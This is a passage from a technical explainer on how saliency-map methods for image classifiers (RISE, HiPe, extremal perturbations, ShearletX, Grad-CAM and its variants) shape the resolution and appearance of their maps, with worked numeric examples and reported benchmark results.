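The map is a weighted sum of the masks, so its appearance comes from step 2. Neighbouring pixels in a row or column of a mask differ by at most 1/37. The average value of a mask, E[M], is 0.5, so neighbouring pixels in the finished map differ by at most about 1/18 of the average score. This holds for every classifier, so even if a network relied on a single pixel, RISE would show a soft blob roughly the size of a grid cell or larger.

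The random offset in step 3 removes traces of the grid by making each mask divide the image a little differently. Without it, the cells would be in the same places in every mask and the result would be an interpolated 7×7 map. As with overlapping occlusion squares, shifting the grid can locate a peak to within less than one cell, but it doesn't make the blob much narrower.

Masking each pixel independently would in principle allow finer detail, but Petsiuk and colleagues avoid it because slight changes to pixel values can significantly alter a classifier's score, as adversarial attacks do. Masking this way would also allow far more possible masks, so a good estimate would need more samples.

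### Why too few masks leave blotches

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a pixel's value in a RISE map is the mean prediction when that pixel is included, if one ignores the soft edges of the masks. An unimportant pixel therefore has the average score over all the masks as its value, rather than zero. The object has to stand out against this background level, so random errors in the background can be as visible as the object.

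Suppose the scores of the masked images have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If we again ignore the soft edges, the formula in step 5 gives an unimportant pixel the value 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.41/√N. The error is 0.04 for 100 masks and 0.005 for 8,000. If the object's true value is 0.35, it exceeds the background by 0.05, which is hardly larger than the error after 100 masks but about ten times the error after 8,000.

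These errors appear as blotches rather than specks because they are sums of the same soft masks. Pixels within one cell width of each other usually have similar random errors, so they become too bright or too dark together. RISE's maps are smooth but can still be noisy, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods, claims that its soft masks produce "smooth, noise-free saliency maps". Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which background noise remained even with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They attribute the noise partly to the limited number of masks and say that it occurs especially when objects vary in size.

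### Finer grids cost more runs

Most of these settings directly determine how many times the classifier runs. The LIME and RISE figures below, and the 64-pixel squares, come from Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Runs per map |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 32-pixel squares, steps of 32 | 49 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel squares, steps of 8 | 441 |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel squares, steps of 8 | 625 |
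| LIME | 1,000 |
| RISE, 7×7 grid | 4,000 or 8,000 |

Halving the width of non-overlapping occlusion squares quadruples the number of model runs. Halving the cell width in random masks can increase the number of runs much more. Each cell then covers a quarter of the area, so if the evidence is spread evenly, its effect on the score is about a quarter as large. The random error falls only with the square root of the number of masks, so keeping the same ratio of effect to error takes about 16 times as many masks. By this rough estimate, a 14×14 grid needs 128,000 masks to match 8,000 masks on a 7×7 grid.

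Masks with small cells are also less likely to leave an object fully visible. An object that fills one cell of a 7×7 grid is fully visible in half the masks. On a 28×28 grid the same object covers 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 keeps all of them. A partly visible object still provides some information, but a classifier that needs the whole object will rarely give a high score.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that RISE maps settled quickly but were coarse with fewer than about 6 cells per side. With more than 12, they were noisy unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Sakowicz also replaced the square cells with the irregular polygons of a Voronoi mesh, in which each polygon contains the points closest to one random centre, and softened their edges with a Gaussian blur. The new masks modestly improved RISE's results on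 a test that removes or restores pixels in order of importance. On a test of whether the brightest point falls on the object, they helped only when the cells were large. Cell shape therefore seems to matter less than cell size.

### Dividing only the important regions

Most of an image may be irrelevant to its class, so masking all of it in fine detail wastes many model runs. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduces Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) to avoid this. HiPe starts with large squares that overlap by half. For a 224×224 image, it uses 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide. It fills each square with its average colour and uses any drop in the model's score to update the map.

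The method then sets a threshold halfway between the map's lowest and highest values, so a map with values from 0 to 0.6 has a threshold of 0.3. HiPe divides the regions that reach the threshold into smaller overlapping squares, masks these in turn, and repeats until the squares reach a minimum size or no region qualifies. A single region with a very high value raises the threshold and quickly excludes the rest. Cooper and colleagues report that HiPe was more than 20 times faster than existing methods that treat the classifier as a black box, with maps of comparable or better quality on their tests.

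HiPe doesn't smooth its masks, so its maps are built from hard-edged squares, small where masking changed the score strongly and large elsewhere. A dark area may look uniform only because HiPe never divided it. If masking a small object lowers the score only slightly at the first stage, the object's region falls below the threshold and isn't subdivided.

The same idea works with Shapley values. SHAP's Partition Explainer starts with the whole image and repeatedly cuts rectangles in half along their longer side, so its maps are patchworks of rectangles. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace the rectangles with regions that follow the image. Their algorithm first builds a tree from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and keeps merging the two adjacent regions whose union has the lowest value of

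(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

Regions of similar colour merge early, and the area term keeps the tree fairly balanced. The method then works from the top down, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest total Shapley value into the two parts that were merged to form it. It stops when it has used its budget of classifier runs, which was 100, 500 or 1,000 in the experiments.

The choice of where to split matters because dividing the whole image finely takes many runs. Each extra level of a balanced tree doubles the number of regions but roughly quadruples the number of runs, since the method measures each region's effect with different combinations of the others present. Five levels would give 32 equal regions but take about 1,000 runs. Rashid and colleagues report that regions following the image reach the relevant object with fewer splits than rectangles do.

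ShapBPT can also correct a poor division that LIME would have to keep. If a region contains both an ear and a piece of wall, splitting it again may separate them. The possible borders still come from the photograph's colours, because ShapBPT builds the whole tree before the classifier runs, and the scores determine which of those borders appear in the map.

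## Fitting a mask to one image

Occlusion, LIME and RISE generate their masks without using the classifier's responses. If the classifier's gradients are available, an optimiser can use them to search for a good mask directly. It calculates how a small change to each mask value would affect the class score, adjusts all the values at once, and repeats this hundreds of times.

A mask with one value per pixel could show very fine detail, but the optimiser tends to find patterns of specks that fool the classifier. The methods below prevent this in different ways, which largely determine how their maps look.

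### Three terms in one objective

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out the Meaningful Perturbations method as a "deletion game", a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. In the mask m, a value m(u) of 1 keeps location u and 0 deletes it, usually by blurring. The optimiser minimises

λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β + E[f(masked image)]

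The first term is the area penalty, which grows with the amount deleted. The second is a form of total variation, where ∇m(u) is the differences between neighbouring mask values and β is the power applied to each difference. The third is the score that remains after masking, averaged over small random shifts between mask and image. Fong and Vedaldi also describe a "preservation game", in which the goal is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high.

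Their usual settings are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with the class probability as the score. The mask has 28×28 values, which they enlarge eightfold and blur. If both penalties are summed over these 784 cells, deleting the whole image adds only 0.08 to the area penalty. Deleting one isolated cell adds 0.0001 to the area penalty and, because the cell has four borders, 0.04 to the variation penalty. A checkerboard over the whole mask would have 1,512 borders and add about 15 to the variation penalty, while the probability can fall by at most 1. The variation penalty therefore affects the map's appearance far more than the area penalty.

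The power of 3 favours smooth masks over blocky ones even more strongly than the squared form of total variation does. Before multiplication by λ₂, four steps of 0.25 add only 0.06 to the penalty, while a single jump of 1 adds 1. A soft slope around an object therefore has a lower penalty than a sharp edge, even if the classifier's evidence stops abruptly at the object's outline.

### Why a free mask scatters

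Suppose that deleting the first pixel in a row of eight lowers the score by 0.3, deleting the second raises it by 0.3, and so on in alternation. If these effects add up, deleting the whole row changes nothing, but deleting every other pixel, starting with the first, lowers the score by 1.2. An optimiser that can set each pixel separately will find this scattered pattern.

Adversarial perturbations work in much the same way. They combine many small changes whose slight effects on the score add up. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that added structured swirls along the rim of a cup and made a network misclassify it. Another mask, for a photograph with a pole, put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole unchanged.

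The row of eight pixels also shows how their three safeguards work:

- **A coarse mask.** If one mask value covers two pixels, every deletion removes one pixel that lowers the score and one that raises it, so the pattern gains nothing.
- **Jitter.** If the image shifts by one pixel, the same mask deletes the four pixels that raise the score. Averaged over both positions, the gain is zero.
- **The variation penalty.** The alternating mask has seven full jumps, and the optimiser has to pay for each of them.

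Jitter removes patterns that work only in one exact position, but it doesn't directly favour any particular appearance. The coarse grid and the variation penalty, however, rule out fine detail even when the classifier depends on it. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, and attributed this to the area and variation penalties.

### Extremal perturbations

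The penalties are also hard to weigh against each other, because a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common scale. Changing λ₁ or λ₂ gives a different mask, with no clear reason to prefer one. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) therefore fix the area in advance and allow only smooth masks. They then search for the mask of that area with the highest class score.

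To fix the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has the right total, but its squared distance from the target is 1.6, so it incurs a heavy penalty. But Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) point out in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* that an optimiser can satisfy a plain area penalty by dimming the whole mask.

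Smoothness comes from an operation called max-convolution. The optimiser adjusts a hidden mask, and each hidden value spreads to its neighbours through a kernel, a small pattern that is highest in the centre. Where several spread values overlap, the largest one counts. Suppose the kernel is 1 at its centre, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Hidden mask | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
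| Ordinary smoothing | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Max-convolution | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

Ordinary smoothing would leave the mask half transparent at its peak. Max-convolution keeps the full value, and Fong and colleagues prove that the resulting mask can't change faster across the image than the kernel does. In practice they use a softened maximum, which is easier to optimise. The kernel is flat in the middle and falls off at its rim, so the masks look like merged discs with soft edges and can't single out one pixel, even if the classifier relies on it.

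Repeating the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image gives the smallest area that preserves the original score. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, below that size, increasing the area never lowered the score. But a region that preserves the score needn't contain everything that influences it. Keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher score than keeping all of it, so the rest probably contained evidence against the class.

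The masks are nearly binary and have no single brightest point. To test whether the brightest point falls on the object, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a 224-pixel image. The gradual slopes in this version come from adding the masks and blurring the sum.

### Masks from a coordinate network

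In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) replace the grid of mask values with a small neural network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired mask area as inputs and outputs the mask value at that pixel. They fit a new network to each image, which takes about three minutes per image.

The network is a continuous function, so nearby coordinates tend to have similar mask values. Networks of this type tend to learn functions that vary slowly, so Byra and Skibbe encode the coordinates as waves of several frequencies to allow finer detail. They then smooth the output with a filter modelled on the one used for extremal perturbations. This filter still limits the detail, so the mask's smoothness comes only partly from the network.

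The area input has a clearer benefit because it lets a single network produce masks of every size, and their regions grow more continuously as the area increases. Extremal perturbations run a separate search for each area, so a 5% mask can fall outside the 10% mask.

Byra and Skibbe measured precision, the share of a mask that lies on the labelled object, for two ResNet50 classifiers. They used 752 ImageNet images with detailed object outlines and 2,230 difficult images with rectangular object boxes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs.

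| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Coordinate network | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The difference between the last two methods on PASCAL VOC was not statistically significant. The RISE and Grad-CAM results also depend on cut-offs that Byra and Skibbe chose by hand to turn the maps into masks. More importantly, masks that stay on the object score higher on precision, even if the classifier also relies on the background.

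Experiments by Byra and Skibbe suggest that a single compact mask can make the evidence look more concentrated than it is. They fitted a second and a third mask to each ImageNet image, with a penalty for overlapping the earlier ones. Precision fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. For a photograph of a boat, a series of five masks included parts of the boat, the water and the sky. Even without the overlap penalty, different starting weights sometimes produced masks in entirely different places.

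### Wavelets and shearlets

The mask doesn't have to cover locations. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a set of coefficients, each of which describes variation at one scale, position and orientation. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, can describe the row 9, 7, 2, 2 with four numbers:

- 5, the average of the row
- 3, because the two halves average 5 + 3 and 5 − 3
- 1, because the left half is 8 + 1 and 8 − 1
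- 0, because the right half doesn't vary

Setting the third number to zero and reversing the transform gives 8, 8, 2, 2, which keeps the large step but removes the fine variation.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a method called CartoonX. The optimiser fits a mask that keeps as few wavelet coefficients as possible and replaces the rest with noise, while changing the classifier's output as little as possible. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large area with an even shade, but a sharp edge needs many fine ones, so edges tend to survive only where the classifier's output depends on them. The result looks like a simplified drawing, with flat or softly shaded areas and a few crisp outlines.

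Kolek and colleagues stress that this picture is an altered image that is enough to preserve the decision, not a heatmap, so a dark area may be a dark object that mattered. In tests on 100 ImageNet images, CartoonX kept the classifier's output closer to the original using few coefficients than the pixel-based methods did using few pixels. Most of the wavelets they tried in CartoonX gave similar pictures, but the Haar wavelet gave pictures made of large squares.

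ShearletX, a later method from *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), uses shearlets. These are elongated and point in many directions, so they represent edges more efficiently. The method also penalises the brightness left in the picture, which removes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need. The extra detail takes more computation, because a 256×256 image has 49 shearlet coefficients per pixel in each colour channel. One explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 12 for an extremal perturbation.

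Their main argument is that a mask can create false edges. If a pixel mask drops from 1 to 0 in the middle of an even grey sky, multiplying the image by the mask creates an edge that the photograph doesn't contain. With enough freedom, the optimiser can form shapes from these edges. In a photograph of a barn, an unsmoothed pixel mask produced an artificial barn.

Kolek and colleagues prove that masking the shearlet coefficients of a continuous image can't create a new edge. Where the image has no edge, its coefficients shrink very quickly at finer scales. An edge there would need larger coefficients, and a mask can only shrink them. They prove a similar result for wavelets. The proof applies only approximately to digital images, because they have a finest scale.

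To test this, they computed a "hallucination score", the number of edge pixels that appeared in an explanation but not in the photograph, divided by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. Across 500 ImageNet images, unsmoothed pixel masks scored extremely high. ShearletX scored far lower, and extremal perturbations scored lower still, with almost no false edges. The argument therefore applies to unsmoothed pixel masks but not to smooth ones.

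A smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern from what lies beside it, but ShearletX could isolate a harp from the child playing it. ShearletX also retained more class probability than smooth masks for the amount of image information it kept, on all three measures of information that Kolek and colleagues tried. On one of these measures, unsmoothed pixel masks scored highest, so a high ratio of class probability to information doesn't rule out artefacts.

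The proof doesn't rule out misleading shapes either, because removing some edges changes what the remaining ones seem to depict. In one example, a classifier misclassified a dog on a leopard-patterned chair as an Egyptian cat, and in the CartoonX picture the dog's head and parts of the chair formed a cat. The classifier may well have combined them in the same way, but a search for a simple picture that keeps the label "Egyptian cat" would also favour such a shape.

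### What replaces the deleted part

What fills the deleted areas affects how easily a mask can create false edges. A constant colour contrasts with most photographs, so every border in the mask can become an edge. Noise has a similar effect, but a blur contrasts less. Fong and Vedaldi found artefacts especially common with constants and noise. Their mask that altered the sky used a constant colour, with the same penalty weights as their usual blurred version. This suggests the penalties may not be enough if the fill is poor.

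*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared six ways of filling in the removed parts of an image, using a method called FIDO. FIDO learns the probability of keeping or dropping each location, rather than a single mask. It repeatedly draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities, with a penalty on variation between neighbouring locations. The finished map is a 56×56 grid of probabilities, enlarged by bilinear interpolation.

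Filling the masked region with the average colour, random colours or a blur tended to give maps with more artefacts. These fills did not use the rest of the image or only blurred it. A local average and two kinds of network trained to complete images, which all used the visible surroundings, gave more concentrated maps. On 1,971 images, the stronger of the two networks left the smallest share of the map outside the box around the object. Chang and colleagues suggest that crude fills may trigger the classifier's early edge filters.

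They also found more artefacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game. A mask can lower one ImageNet class's probability by raising any of the other 999, but there are fewer ways to keep one particular class's probability high through artefacts.

However, a learned fill makes the map depend on a second network. Kolek and colleagues give the example of an inpainting network that always adds a car to images with a traffic light. A mask could then omit the car, even if the classifier needs it, because the inpainting network restores it. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, a 2021 paper, also argues that existing generative fills over-regularise explanations. A compact map may therefore reflect a good inpainter as well as a classifier that uses compact evidence.

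### Telling the penalty from the classifier

The penalties and smoothing give the highlights soft edges, rounded outlines and a minimum size, whichever classifier is being explained. An experiment by Fong and Vedaldi suggests that the exact contours matter little. They blurred their finished masks further and converted them to binary shapes. On 5,000 images, replacing the regions these simpler shapes covered with a blur, a constant or noise still lowered the class score quickly.

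The location of the highlights depends much more on the classifier. Chang and colleagues applied FIDO with the same settings to the same photograph of a bird for several networks. The map for AlexNet, an older network, emphasised the body, while those for VGG and ResNet emphasised the head. Fong and colleagues also found that their masks changed substantially when they replaced VGG16's trained weights with random ones.

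Irregular mask shapes can also be informative if the settings stay fixed. Fong and Vedaldi fitted masks to ordinary images and to versions with an adversarial pattern too faint to see. The masks for the altered images looked abnormal, and a separate network distinguished the two kinds of mask with 93.6% accuracy. The penalties were the same for both, so the difference must come from how the classifier responded to the image.

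A highlighted location is also easy to check by blurring it and running the classifier again. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the fitted mask sharply lowered it. An unhighlighted location is harder to interpret. The mask may omit it because it doesn't affect the classifier's output, because the penalty for including it outweighed the benefit, or because blurring another region was already enough to lower the probability.

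## Weighting feature maps: class activation methods

Class activation methods take the feature maps that a convolutional network has already computed for an image, give each one a weight for the class in question, and add them up, rather than searching for a mask. The result looks like a soft blob because the feature maps are small and the last step enlarges their sum.

### From the class score to a map

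Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces the feature maps, global average pooling replaces each map with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of channel k at cell (i, j), Z for the number of cells, and wₖ for the weight that connects channel k to the class. The score is then

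y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so this equals

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The bracketed term gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the map. The class score is their average, so each cell contributes to it in exact proportion to its value.

For example, take a row of four cells and three channels that respond to ears, fur and grass:

| Channel | Weight for "dog" | Activations |
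|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| Grass | −1 | 3, 0, 0, 1 |

The channel averages are 1, 1.5 and 1, which gives a score of 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. The map's values are −3, 10, 2 and 1, which also average 2.5.

ResNet50 ends in this way, but VGG16 has several fully connected layers after its feature maps. Zhou and colleagues removed such layers, added a new convolutional layer and trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. These changes raised VGG16's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The resulting map explains the modified network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

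Grad-CAM works without changing the network. It has four steps.

1. Compute the derivative of the raw class score with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the derivatives over each channel to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the weighted channels and replace negative values with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.

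In the dog example, raising one ear activation by 1 raises the channel's average activation by 1/4 and the score by 0.5. The derivative is therefore 0.5 in every cell of that channel, so the channel's weight, which is the average derivative, is also 0.5. The other two weights are 0.25 and −0.25, and the map before step 3 is −0.75, 2.5, 0.5, 0.25. This is the CAM map divided by 4, and the difference disappears when the values are scaled for display. *Grad-CAM* proves this result in general. If the network has more layers after the feature maps, the derivative can differ from cell to cell. The average derivative is then an approximation, and the map's values no longer have to add up to the score.

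Step 3 gives the maps their dark, empty backgrounds. It also improves localisation. In a test that draws a box around the bright area and compares it with a labelled box, *Grad-CAM* reports an error of 59.65% with this step and 74.98% without it. However, the step also makes cells that count against the class look the same as cells that have no effect. In the example, the first cell is dark after step 3 even though it counts strongly against "dog".

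### Forty-nine numbers

For a 224×224 image, a Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 displays 50,176 values, all interpolated from the 49 numbers in a 7×7 grid. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation generates 99.9% of the values in such a map.

Each displayed value is a weighted average of at most four neighbouring cells. If one cell in the middle of the grid has the value 1 and all the others are 0, the enlarged map rises from 0 to 1 over 32 pixels along a row through that cell's centre, then falls back to 0 over the next 32. The highlight is therefore 64 pixels wide at its base and 32 pixels wide at half its height. Even if the network relied on an eye only 10 pixels across, the map would show a blob of this size. With nearest-neighbour enlargement, it would show a hard-edged square 32 pixels wide.

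Blending can't separate nearby pieces of evidence either. An average is never larger than the largest value in it, so no new peak can appear between two cell centres. Two eyes 20 pixels apart may fall in the same cell, or in two adjacent cells that merge into one highlight. Two separate peaks in a row need a darker cell between them, so they must be at least 64 pixels apart.

A finer grid relaxes these limits. VGG16's 14×14 grid halves them, but *Grad-CAM* still shows a photograph in which the map missed some bicycles, and suggests that the grid is too coarse for such thin objects. Zhou and colleagues compared a version of the GoogLeNet classifier with a 7×7 grid to a modified one with a 14×14 grid. The modified network had a lower localisation error (43.0% against 49.3%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right), even though it was worse at classification. It also had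 an extra convolutional layer and further training, so the finer grid may not account for the whole improvement.

### A cell depends on more than its square

The receptive field of a cell is the area of the image that can affect its activation. It grows with depth. A 3×3 filter takes in one more cell on each side, and every pooling step doubles the number of pixels between neighbouring cells. For VGG16, the arithmetic gives:

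| Block | Pixels between cells | Width of receptive field at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 16 | 196 |

Grad-CAM displays each cell of the last block mainly on a 16×16-pixel square, but the cell can depend on a 196×196-pixel area, which is 150 times as large. In ResNet50, the last cells have receptive fields over 400 pixels wide, so the central cell can depend on every pixel in the image.

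Pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, because more paths through the network connect them to the cell. With two successive filters, each three pixels wide, three paths connect the middle pixel to the output, but only one connects each outermost pixel. This is probably why class activation maps usually highlight the right object. But a cell over the grass next to a dog may well be bright because of the dog.

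### Choosing the weights

Most later methods keep the weighted sum and change only how they compute the weights.

| Method | Weight of a channel |
|---|---|
| CAM | Its weight in the classifier's final linear layer |
| Grad-CAM | Plain average of its gradients |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of its gradients |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image after masking it with the channel |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score without the channel |
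| Opti-CAM | Value found by optimisation for the image |

A plain average gives larger weights to channels that matter in many cells. On a 7×7 grid, a channel with a gradient of 4.9 in ten cells and zero elsewhere gets a weight of 1, but one with the same gradient in a single cell gets 0.1. A channel that matters only for a small second dog may therefore barely show on the map. Grad-CAM++ reduces this effect by weighting some cells more heavily in the average. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, credits it with better results on images with several instances of the same object.

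Score-CAM uses no gradients. For each channel, it enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. The feature maps serve as soft masks, much like those in RISE, but they come from the network instead of being random. This takes one run per channel, or 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet50, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

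Descriptions of Score-CAM's weights differ. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) subtract the score of a baseline image, such as a black one, from each masked image's score. Pham subtracts the original image's score instead, then applies a softmax across the channels. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a softmax, so the choice of reference image makes no difference in Pham's version. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against the class. If the scores are probabilities, the largest weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest, and the map is close to a plain sum of the feature maps.

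Ablation-CAM removes a channel instead of using it as a mask. In the dog example, setting the ear channel to zero lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, a relative fall of 0.8. The weights for fur and grass are 0.6 and −0.4. After negative values are dropped and the brightest cell is scaled to 1, the maps are:

| Weights | Map |
|---|---|
| CAM or Grad-CAM | 0, 1, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0, 1, 0.27, 0.18 |
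| Fur only | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grass only | 1, 0, 0, 0.33 |

The last two rows are extreme cases rather than real methods. They show that weights can stretch the highlight over three cells or move it to the other end of the row.

Opti-CAM masks the image with the weighted sum of the feature maps and adjusts the weights until the masked image gets a high class score. This resembles the preservation game for fitted masks, but the optimiser adjusts one number per channel instead of one per location. A weighted sum of coarse feature maps can't form a pattern of specks, so Opti-CAM doesn't need a penalty on variation.

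Each feature map has one value per cell, so their weighted sum does too, and no choice of weights can add detail smaller than a cell. The weights can still change the pattern across the grid considerably, because there are 2,048 channels and only 49 cells. Recipro-CAM, which Pham also describes, has the same limit although it doesn't use channel weights. It keeps one cell of the feature maps at a time, sets the rest to zero and records the score, which gives one score per cell, or 49 on a 7×7 grid.

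Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, address saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is close to zero because the score has levelled off. They replace the plain gradient with an average over altered versions of the image and describe the resulting maps as sharper than Grad-CAM's. They still finish by enlarging a coarse grid with bilinear interpolation, so "sharper" can only mean that fewer cells are bright or that brightness falls off faster from cell to cell.

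### Why earlier layers aren't enough

Earlier layers have finer grids. The first block of VGG16 has one cell per pixel, and the first convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a 112×112 grid. A class activation method applied there would give much finer maps, but early channels respond to edges and colours in any object. A single weight for an edge channel highlights both the edges of a dog and those of the fence behind it. *Grad-CAM* found that its maps became progressively worse at locating a cat when they were computed from shallower layers.

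Englebert and colleagues measured this decline on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two tests. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels from the most to the least salient, and averages the class probability along the way. The deletion test replaces pixels with blur in the same order, so a low average is better. The combined score is the insertion average minus the deletion average. With Score-CAM-style weights, it fell from 0.40 in the last block of VGG16 to 0.17 in the first.

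With ResNet50, by contrast, moving back from the 7×7 grid to a 14×14 one raised the combined score from 0.33 to 0.37. The 28×28 grid still scored higher than the 7×7 grid, at 0.35, but the score fell to 0.19 at 112×112. A moderately earlier layer can therefore be a better choice than the last one, at least when the last grid is very coarse.

### Taking detail from gradients

Guided Grad-CAM, also from *Grad-CAM*, adds detail to the coarse Grad-CAM map by enlarging it and multiplying it by a finer map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient that passes only positive values back through the network. The product can show the stripes of a tiger cat. But guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both, so the class information comes almost entirely from the Grad-CAM map. The stripes may appear because they are strong features of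 the photograph rather than because they matter for "tiger cat".

LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM multiply each activation by its own gradient, without first averaging the gradients over the channel, and combine the results from several layers. Suppose an edge channel has an activation of 1 at four locations, two on a dog with gradients of 0.5 and two on a fence with gradients of −0.5. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM would give the channel a weight of 0. Multiplying at each location gives 0.5 on the dog and −0.5 on the fence, which keeps the dog's edges and drops the fence's.

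Jalwana and colleagues explain that gradients react strongly to small changes in the signal, and that Grad-CAM's averaging suppresses these fluctuations but loses fine detail. If all four locations lie on the dog, their gradients might be 1.4, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Grad-CAM would use the average and give 0.5 everywhere. The location-by-location product gives 1.4, 0, 0.9 and 0.1 once the negative value is set to zero, which looks scattered.

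Englebert and colleagues saw this in their comparison. The LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM maps looked more detailed than ordinary class activation maps but also noisier, about halfway towards gradient maps. They also measured how much each map changed when the image changed very slightly. LayerCAM's maps changed 1.5 times as much as Grad-CAM's on VGG16 and 2.8 times as much on ResNet50. This measures instability rather than scatter, but noisy gradients would cause both.

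### Larger copies of the image

CAMERAS, the method of Jalwana and colleagues, still uses the last layer but runs the classifier on progressively larger copies of the image, up to about 1,000 pixels wide. At that size, the last grid of a ResNet has about 31 cells per side, and each cell corresponds to a patch roughly 7 pixels wide in the original photograph.

The method enlarges the activations and gradients from every copy to the size of the original image, averages each over the copies, and then multiplies them location by location. To protect against noise, it averages over sizes, whereas Grad-CAM averages over cells. A network may misclassify a photograph at an unusual size, so CAMERAS leaves out any copy for which the prediction changes. Enlarging the photograph shrinks the receptive fields relative to the objects, although it adds no information. VGG16's 196-pixel receptive field covers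 88% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 20% of a 1,000-pixel one.

Jalwana and colleagues tested the maps on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, whose images show everyday scenes that often contain many objects. They used the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's brightest point lies on the labelled object. The figures are percentages of hits.

| Classifier and images | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|
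| VGG16, PASCAL VOC | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| VGG16, COCO | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50, PASCAL VOC | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| ResNet50, COCO | 57.3 | 69.9 |

Jalwana and colleagues attribute the larger gains on ResNet50 to its better performance as a classifier. Another plausible reason is that its original grid is coarser, with a quarter as many cells as VGG16's. The pointing game uses only one point of each map, so it tests location, not detail. Jalwana and colleagues also designed a measure that gives higher scores to maps that preserve the class probability with little total brightness. With a ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM scored 2.33, but this measure favours small highlights by design.

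In their examples, the added detail revealed a difference that a 7×7 map could not have shown. The maps of two classifiers concentrated on the individual knots of the fence for the class "chain-link fence", but followed the longer structure of the chains for "swing".

### Merging layers without gradients

Poly-CAM, from Englebert and colleagues, gets its detail from the activations of earlier layers, without using gradients. It starts with an ordinary class activation map of the last layer. It then enlarges this map to the grid of an earlier layer, usually doubling its width and height, and multiplies it by a class activation map of that layer. Repeating this step enlarges the map from 14×14 to 224×224 on VGG16, and from 7×7 to 112×112 on ResNet50.

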